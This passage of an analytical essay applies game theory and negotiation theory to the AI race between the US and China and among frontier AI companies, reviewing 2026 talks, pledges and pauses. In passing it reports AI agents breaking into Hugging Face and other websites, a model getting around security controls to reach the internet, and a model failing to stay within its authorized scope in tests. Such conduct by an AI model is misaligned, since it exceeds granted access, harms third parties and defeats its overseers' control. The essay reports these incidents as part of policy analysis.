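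The game becomes chicken only if the haste of mutual racing adds risk. Suppose a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to each side and a lone racer has a 4% chance of causing one. Racing alone is worth 51, so it still beats the halt. Yielding to a lone racer is worth 0.96 × (−100) + 0.04 × (−1,000) = −136. If the risk of catastrophe under mutual racing is s, mutual racing is worth 35 − 1,040s to the leader and −45 − 960s to the laggard. The laggard would rather yield once s is above about 9.5%, and the leader once it is above about 16.4%. Mutual racing must therefore be roughly four times as dangerous as racing alone before the game is chicken for both sides. Between the two thresholds, the laggard yields and the leader races on, which is a victory for the leader.

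A game of Chicken would not produce a halt by itself either. Each side would still most want to race while the other yields, so each would have a reason to look reckless and wait for the other to back down. The danger of mutual racing would give both a strong motive to talk, but any agreement would need enforcing.

Zartman's description also fits some of his own cases awkwardly. In a game of chicken, a party would rather surrender than keep fighting an opponent that won't stop. Neither side in El Salvador surrendered after the November 1989 offensive, and the fighting continued during the talks. Both sides apparently preferred a painful war to defeat and a negotiated peace to the war, which is compatible with a prisoner's dilemma. The change was in how much each side expected to gain by fighting.

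The worked example can represent that change without becoming a game of chicken. If both sides expect a race between them to end without a winner, and value that result at 0, racing is worth −5 to each. The leader's gain from halting rises from 5 points to 45. If they also conclude that a surprise push would fail, racing while the other side halts is no longer attractive, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. This may be a better description of many hurting stalemates than Zartman's.

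### Models in which rivals choose how much risk to take

The worked example treats the level of danger as fixed, but real developers can trade safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

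Three other quantities determine how much safety the teams give up: the number of teams, n; their enmity, e, which is how much a team minds losing; and the range of their capabilities, μ. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) whenever μ is less than en.

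With two teams and both e and μ set to 1, the model gives a 50% chance of disaster. Having five teams raises the chance to 80%, while halving the enmity between two teams lowers it to zero. If the two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance rises to 67%, because a leader with a close rival gives up more safety to stay ahead. So evidence that the rivals are level, which might help them recognize a stalemate, can also make the race more dangerous. But the teams in the model cannot stop or negotiate, so it does not show that such evidence would prevent a deal.

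*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) qualifies the point about information with a later model, in which revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less if they discover a wide gap in capabilities, but they cut safety drastically if they discover a narrow one. On balance, public information is safer than private information, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning. The exception applies to the kind of race that people who expect a decisive advantage have in mind.

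*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, adds the option of waiting. Two states learn about a technology over time, and each can deploy it early or wait until it understands the dangers better. Both consider a disaster worse than losing. A laggard tends to wait if it is far behind or only moderately hostile, but a capable and very hostile laggard gambles on deploying early because that is its best chance of winning. In that situation, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

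They also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger. In one low-enmity example, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above that level the laggard can wait, and above about 20% both states can hold back until they are level. As in the worked example, restraint starts at a threshold, so a small improvement in safety can bring the risk below it and lead the rivals to stop holding back.

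Newer models disagree about whether danger leads to restraint:

- *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a larger shared catastrophe does not deter racing. It widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", in which players deploy early even though they expect a negative result.
- *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. It derives the costs of uncontrolled superintelligence at which pausing is in a state's own interest. These depend on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage and uncertainty about the technology.
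- *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which unsafe development pays better in every round and builds up a risk of a setback. Only the winner can suffer that setback.

The first result resembles the cancellation in the worked example. A player that expects its rival to deploy anyway cannot avoid the shared catastrophe by waiting, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect its choice. The size matters again once both sides can stop together, because a joint halt removes the danger. The third game has no shared danger, so a losing side has nothing to fear from the winner's recklessness and one less reason to negotiate.

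*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also finds that sharing enough of the prize can close the suicide region. The worked example gives a similar result even without a catastrophe. If the winner must give the loser more than 55 points, racing alone is worth less than the halt and the game becomes a trust dilemma. But a winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to hand them over.

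### A deal in which the leader still wins

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model an agreement that avoids some of this problem. Two states make small advances in AI, any of which might be the last step to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Research can also cause failures that harm both states. Under the agreement, the laggard stops its research, and whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

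Whether this works can depend on the size of the gap. Stafford and Trager give four conditions that are together sufficient for what they call the Goldilocks effect:

1. Discoveries come quickly enough.
2. The benefit from each small advance is in a middle range, high enough that even a distant laggard would race without a deal.
3. The chance that any one discovery leads to transformative AI is low enough.
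4. The combined benefit of winning and cost of losing is high enough.

When all four conditions hold, the agreement can enforce itself if the gap between the states is from G′ to G″. Outside that range, both states race until one of them wins. In one numerical example, only a gap of two discoveries works. At a gap of one, the laggard thinks its chance of overtaking the leader is too good to give up. At three or more, the leader is too safe to share. The model measures the gap in discoveries, so it cannot be used to tell whether a lead of six to nine months falls within the range.

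The fourth condition is consistent with the worked example's result about defeat. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share whatever the gap, because it has too little to fear from a race. If the small advances are valuable enough, no gap prevents racing. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind may drop out without a deal.

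Paying the laggard to stop can fail where sharing technology works. Under a payment deal, the leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still, and eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten to race again. The leader then has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will resume racing before that point, so the leader will stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal.

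Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. The treaty shows that such a trade is possible, but the United States and the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, so neither had to stop pursuing the prize or trust the other to share it.

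If the most confident participants in the AI race are right about it, the third condition is the hardest to meet. The laggard accepts eventual defeat because it expects a long period of shared technology first. A government that thought the next few discoveries might give its rival a decisive advantage would expect very little in return for stopping. The paper is a preliminary draft that relies partly on numerical calculations, so its reasoning deserves more weight than its exact boundaries.

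Even so, the model directly challenges premise 1. Its leader makes real concessions while being certain of winning, provided that the agreement holds. The laggard has given up on victory, as a defender of ripeness theory could point out, but a hurting stalemate requires both sides to do so. Premise 1 is therefore too strong as a claim about what rational rivals could do. It may still describe what real governments usually do, since few of them have had a way to enforce such an agreement.

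## What the American and Chinese governments believe they can win

Premise 2 of the pessimistic argument is that officials in Washington and Beijing expect one side to win decisively. Zartman would look for statements from them that the competition is painful and deadlocked, that they can't bear escalation, and that they see a way out. In late 2026, American leaders were saying openly that they were ahead in AI and meant to stay ahead. Chinese leaders spoke of cooperation and human control and said little about who would win, while China kept developing the chips it would need to catch up.

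### American officials on staying ahead

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. It reasoned that whichever country had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. These are benefits of a lasting lead, which a rival could survive.

President Trump has since used more absolute language. On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he told reporters that the United States was first in AI and China second, and added that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. SI stands for "super intelligence", now the administration's name for AI in general. Trump had just told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that Americans had already invented it, according to Interfax-Ukraine, so his use of the term covers more than the far-superhuman systems that Bostrom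 and Aschenbrenner have in mind. The remark may mean little more than that the leading AI industry will be enormously valuable, although it sounds like premise 2.

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, described a more modest aim on 1 December. He said the United States was not seeking China's "strangulation" or a change of regime, but insisted on a favorable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Colby was discussing strategy as a whole, and reassurance was useful days before another Trump–Xi meeting. Still, a government that expected AI to let it dictate terms to China would have little reason to settle for a favorable balance.

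Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, gives a defensive reason for racing. He told CNBC that "we must stay ahead" because American labs at the frontier are the best protection against attacks that use Chinese models. In September he had ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". A government can race for defensive reasons without expecting to win anything decisive. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that, on an optimistic reading, Chinese cooperation could change Bessent's position on a pause, which would make the contest a trust dilemma.

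Trump's statements make this reading less likely, because the objections he raised to regulation would all remain if China agreed to stop. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November he told Fox News that he would accept "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed trillions of dollars of value. In his Shenzhen speech, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, the US government's broadcaster VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

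The administration's actions are more informative than its statements. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department increased its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's department therefore helped escalate the contest while he was preparing to negotiate about its risks. He evidently thinks the pressure can work, since he judges China's chips to be "probably many years behind".

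But the same administration still lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under license. It has also restricted American models. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Officials who believed that the next few months would decide everything would probably have done neither. This evidence is limited, because officials may think the H200 is too weak to matter, and a company can keep improving a model that it isn't allowed to sell. Overall, the record is strong evidence that American officials expect to keep a valuable lead, but much weaker evidence that they expect a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed China.

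### What Chinese officials want from AI

Xi has repeatedly called for AI to remain under human control, most recently in Shenzhen, and he has also made clear that he wants China to lead the world in AI. On 28 September, a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry whether a bilateral dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that China was willing to keep talking to the Americans but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). His answer is nearly the opposite of what Trump said in Shenzhen about global rules, but it does not show whether Beijing thinks it can win.

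Observers disagree about what winning would mean to Beijing. Some think China is racing the United States to superintelligence and saying little about it. Others think it mainly wants to spread AI through its economy and does not expect any single breakthrough to decide the competition.

China's official publicity fits the goal of diffusion better. In early December 2026, the industry ministry held a press conference on AI Plus, the state program for using AI across the economy. The ministry said that more than 30% of large industrial companies had adopted AI since a manufacturing program began in late 2025, according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*, a Bulgarian news report. The ministry also promised to concentrate on high-performance chips and basic algorithms, and to encourage research on brain-inspired AI and world models,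 which learn to predict how an environment will behave. Better chips help train frontier models as well as run factories, so these plans are compatible with either goal.

China's chip purchases are harder to reconcile with a belief that the contest will be short. Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because the country is trying to build up its own chip industry. A government that expected the contest to be over in a year or two would probably want every chip it could get. However, Chinese companies may have needed to buy fewer chips because they have also been renting computing power in overseas data centers, which the November rule was meant to curtail. Bessent also has an interest in saying that American policy is working.

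Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the closeness of the race is an obstacle to cooperation. He told a panel covered by VOA that the United States has an advantage, but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. He suspects the limited results of September's diplomacy are already near the most the relationship can accommodate.

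McGuire's argument is consistent with a gap of six to nine months, but it is an American's inference about Chinese expectations. A government mainly interested in diffusion might be content to stay a few months behind, and then it wouldn't need to believe it could catch up.

If McGuire is right, a wider gap would not create a stalemate either, because it would make American leaders more confident of winning while discouraging Chinese leaders.

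### Whether different goals can produce one stalemate

If American officials want the best model and Chinese officials want AI in every factory, both can succeed. In El Salvador, the government and the guerrillas fought for control of the same state, so neither could win without defeating the other. Zartman does not require the parties to want the same thing, but they can be deadlocked only if each blocks something the other wants.

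American and Chinese goals conflict over chips. Companies need chips to run AI as well as to train it, so export controls aimed at China's frontier models can also slow the spread of AI through Chinese industry. The goals also conflict over security, because even a Chinese government with no interest in building superintelligence could not ignore an American attempt to gain a decisive advantage over China. Such a government might consider it a success just to keep the United States from pulling away.

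In the resulting deadlock, American leaders would have spent vast sums without pulling well ahead of China, while Chinese leaders would have most of what they wanted. For China it might be a comfortable stalemate, like the one in Cyprus, with any pain coming from the chip controls rather than the race for better models.

A difference in goals could also make a bargain easier. If Chinese leaders cared mainly about adoption, they would give up little by accepting a limit on frontier development that also bound the Americans, and they might ask for better access to chips in return. But American officials see their control of chips as a way to stay ahead, so they would be especially reluctant to make the concession China would value most.

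### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

Before the talks of September 2026, China's state broadcaster published two principles that many observers took as Beijing's conditions. The first was that the two sides should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was that the United States should show that any rules would apply equally to its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has largely met the second condition, since state attorneys general are already investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers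 from 2028.

The talks took place in the United States during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. China's Commerce Ministry called them the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, presided. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about major AI incidents and to meet again in the last quarter of the year, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue gets under way").

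Trump and Xi then met in Washington. On 25 September the White House confirmed the incident channel and announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese government also confirmed the channel, but the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

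Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents at home, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done that summer. Triolo thought the channel could be useful even when relations were tense, but would last only if both sides could protect the sensitive information passing through it.

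In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue and wanted the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences. The new chip rule followed six days later, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. According to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

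The most specific result came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. No written statement released after the summit includes this agreement, VOA reports. American officials have not explained how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might have to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole, as the Czech news site Centrum.cz notes in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide over life and death"). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting contains no specific limits on military systems. The pledge that Xi made with Biden in 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

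As of early December, there appears to be no public report that the promised November round took place or that either side called it off. United Daily News reported that the two sides had settled on 27 November. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("US–China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still carried a note on 24 November that the dialogue was due that month.

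Trade and military diplomacy have continued, with mixed results. On 24 November, China extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to the United States by two months. The next day, the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Military officials from the two countries met twice in November to discuss crisis communication and unsafe encounters, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

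### Zartman's test applied

The table sets out what each government had said and done by early December 2026.

| Sign of ripeness | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Weak. Officials worry about cyberattacks and AI's "bad elements", but not about the cost of competing. | Partial. Officials object to chip controls and threaten to retaliate. |
| Impasse | Absent. Trump says that the country leads "by a lot". | Absent. China is developing its own chips, and officials have not said that the effort is failing. |
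| Inability to bear escalation | Absent. The administration tightened chip controls three days before a summit. | Weak. Beijing has held off on restoring its minerals ban, but it has kept the threat. |
| A way out | Partial. Trump accepts "joint guardrails" but rejects global rules, and Bessent rejects a pause. | Partial. Beijing supports bilateral talks and a larger role for the United Nations. |

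Neither government appears to perceive a hurting stalemate. The row on impasse is the weakest part of this finding because it relies heavily on what leaders say in public. But Trump and Xi do sometimes say that a contest is unwinnable. In Shenzhen they joined Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Trump made his remark about winning SI the next day. The nuclear statement is an old formula that leaders can repeat at little risk, so its contrast with Trump's remark is only suggestive.

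Trade is a closer comparison, because some of the same officials handle both subjects. In 2025, Trump announced new tariffs and China restricted exports of rare earth elements, which American manufacturers need. Beijing broadened its restrictions that October. Each side could now hurt the other, and within weeks both pulled back after the two presidents reached an understanding in Busan, South Korea. China then suspended some of its export controls for a year.

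Nothing like this has happened in AI yet, though the two disputes are becoming harder to separate. If Beijing answered chip controls by cutting off minerals, American officials would start to feel some of the harm from the AI race, and the trade truce would be in danger. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needs to stop the "spiral" of export controls and should hold off on reimposing its own. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more pressure from Washington after the new Congress takes office in January, because Democrats want stricter enforcement of the controls. This evidence suggests that the United States still has room to escalate, so it is too early to say that escalation has failed.

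### Managing the contest without ending it

The 2026 talks would count against premise 1 only if they were serious bargaining over the race itself. So far the two governments have agreed to keep the race out of the talks. The Chinese broadcaster wanted to separate security threats from technological competition. Bessent made the same distinction when he said that keeping humans in charge of military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

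Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, defends this approach. Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race makes speed the priority and any cooperation look like a concession. Xiao proposes to "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities", starting with exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and ways to communicate about incidents. Neither country would have to stop competing. Judging by Bessent's plans for the dialogue, the two governments seem to be building something much like what Xiao recommends.

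Judged by the two sides' conduct, the talks are not yet serious negotiation, even about these narrower subjects. Neither side has dropped an important demand or given up anything it would miss if the talks collapsed. Nobody can check whether the military agreement is being kept, because the two sides have not defined its terms. The talks do show that governments can cooperate to some extent while one of them expects to win, but this does not refute Premise 1, which is about ending a contest.

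Managing the contest could make it harder or easier to end. A channel that keeps an accident from becoming a crisis makes racing safer, which removes some of the pain that might have led the rivals to reconsider. But it also gives officials practice in dealing with each other and may help each government see a way out. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, expects little of this from summits, and told The Straits Times that the Shenzhen summit would not change the American choice to compete.

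The talks could most easily affect the race itself through testing. The Center for American Progress mentions a Chinese proposal for joint testing, and possibly regulation, of AI capabilities that could cause serious harm. If officials only compare test methods, the competition will continue as before. But if a government complied with a requirement to hold back a model that failed a test, even though it expected the model to extend its lead, that would be a counterexample to premise 1.

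## What AI companies believe they can win

Frontier AI companies have been more open than the two governments about wanting to slow down. Several of their leaders asked for a slower pace in 2026, while the companies kept signing contracts for computing power sized for rapid growth. The companies' contracts and filings show what they expect better than their essays do.

### Why one company might take most of the market

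Revenue from the best model helps pay for the next one, which usually costs more. The company with the most customers also sees the most examples of its models failing.

Customers also move quickly to new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, though many of those customers were probably moving from one version of Claude, Anthropic's model, to the next. A company that released nothing for half a year could lose much of its business. It would probably lose far more by pausing alone than in a joint pause, because customers would have less reason to leave if every company had stopped.

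Price competition makes a single winner less likely. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, cheap open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic, which sells frontier models, still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Since the top model changes every few weeks, the most likely result is a market shared by a few companies that are all afraid to fall behind.

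### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. A company can face legal action for misleading investors, so a prospectus is better evidence of what it believes than an essay, although the prospectus's warnings cover almost anything that could go wrong.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to build better AI. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic therefore believes that a company can fall behind for good, which is close to premise 2, though this does not mean it expects to be the only survivor. OpenAI says it believes in a market where "many companies can succeed", according to Mint's *‘People must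 remain in control of future’*, but that is the market OpenAI wants and may not be the one it expects.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives results from an amended version of the filing. Interim figures like these are usually unaudited.

| Anthropic, 2026 (interim) | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
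| Net loss | $66.3 billion | $23.29 billion |

Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's large net loss in the first half of the year came from an accounting rule, which required the company to revalue notes that investors could exchange for shares as its own value rose. Its cash flow over those six months was positive, at $3.9 billion, and it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Its listing in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

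Anthropic's larger risk is its spending commitments. By the end of September these came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Yeni Şafak, using the first version of the prospectus, counted at least $417 billion that Anthropic would owe whatever happened to its business. A company would sign such contracts only if it expected an enormous market, but they make sense whether it expects to share that market or have it to itself.

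Anthropic agreed to pay a rival, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), up to $120.5 billion for computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The full rate of $3.1 billion a month is more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Google and Amazon, which also compete with Anthropic, own shares in it. A shareholder has a legal claim on a rival's winnings, so it does not have to rely on a promise to share them, at least as long as courts can still enforce the claim.

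### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Yet it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

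On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and blamed "intense competitive pressure" for keeping any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped with the wording.

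OpenAI paused some of its training that summer after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In early September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab could responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced he was leaving and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him about the danger but said Anthropic was trying its best.

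On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. Berkowitz (2026) describes the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that afternoon, and said in published remarks that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was the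 exception, implying three days later that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointing out that Meta had delayed a model on its own, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Later that month OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them got around its security controls and reached the internet. The company says the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

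Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary measures. The company had put off pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November until at least January. After training each model that advanced the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no incident prompted the delay. Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

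Outsiders have little way to check how much these delays cost. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the October prospectus had already disclosed the delay as a risk to investors. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November. Its shares rose 16% on the day of the essay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* ("OpenAI and Anthropic propose slowing AI development"), but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay. Holding back a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra, is better evidence of restraint because the company gives up sales.

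### Pain without an impasse

By Zartman's test, the companies are closer to ripeness than the governments are. They have suffered security failures and a public resignation, and state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI. In his warning about maximum speed, Pachocki comes close to saying that his company cannot bear further escalation. Amodei and Altman both describe a way out and have heard rivals endorse it. Financial strain is the weakest source of pain, at least for Anthropic, which has far more cash than it has spent.

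The impasse is missing, since none of these leaders appears to have said that his company cannot win. Anthropic comes nearest when it warns investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow, but any prospectus would list that kind of risk. The July letter describes a deadlock in which nobody can risk stopping first, though a company in that position may still expect to win. Leaders who privately doubted they could win would also have good reason to keep quiet while raising money.

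OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, although both companies presumably still hope to win. These concessions would be a good counterexample to premise 1 if they slowed the companies down, but evaluators mostly observe. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also finds that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because each has intellectual property to hide.

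### Wanting an enforcer or protecting a lead

Axios describes the companies' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, and their requests fit this description. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious developers do not lose out, and complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing what its rivals do. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei asks for laws to slow frontier AI"), Amodei argues that a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He therefore wants the rules to be compulsory, like those for aircraft and medicines.

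OpenAI's complaint would also fit a trust dilemma. If a company would willingly slow down once it saw its rivals slowing, evaluators could supply the information it needs, but a company that would cheat even then needs the threat of a penalty. Amodei asks for both evaluators and penalties, perhaps because he is unsure which kind of rival he has. It is also unclear what he would want if everyone could be bound. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included those states.

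Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to shape regulation for its own benefit. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that a slowdown would help the labs financially, because each new model costs more than the last. In October a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public, and one of the company's lobbyists promised changes, including to the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says OpenAI worked to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. A company that wanted an enforcer might object to different rules in every state, but it would have little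 reason to object to audits.

Amodei's proposals are harder to explain this way. His rules would apply only to frontier companies and would leave states free to go further. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels until their safeguards had improved to match, and the leader would reach those levels first. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, which would slow the loop that Anthropic's business plan depends on. The economist Alex Tabarrok adds that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. However, Amodei has not said where the frontier begins, so a smaller company cannot tell whether the rules would apply to it.

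The two motives can also coexist, since leaders who sincerely fear the race may still prefer the rules that restrict them least. The prisoner's dilemma better explains what Amodei proposed in November, while OpenAI's opposition to audits fits the critics' view. A clearer test would be whether either company supported a specific law after learning that the law would delay its own next model more than anyone else's.

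### Who can sign for the industry

Unlike rival states, companies have a government above them that can enforce an agreement. The US government could do this for American companies, acting as the sheriff that Fearon's gunslingers needed. It could also impose a slowdown on companies that still expected to win, so the race between them would not have to be ripe for settlement first.

Defeat is also milder for a company. A failing developer can sell itself to a rival or go bankrupt, and its researchers can find work elsewhere. As in the worked example, this may make leaders less willing to stop. Bankruptcy wouldn't necessarily slow AI development, because competitors could buy the company's chips and hire its staff.

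Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree among themselves to slow down, because they could look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

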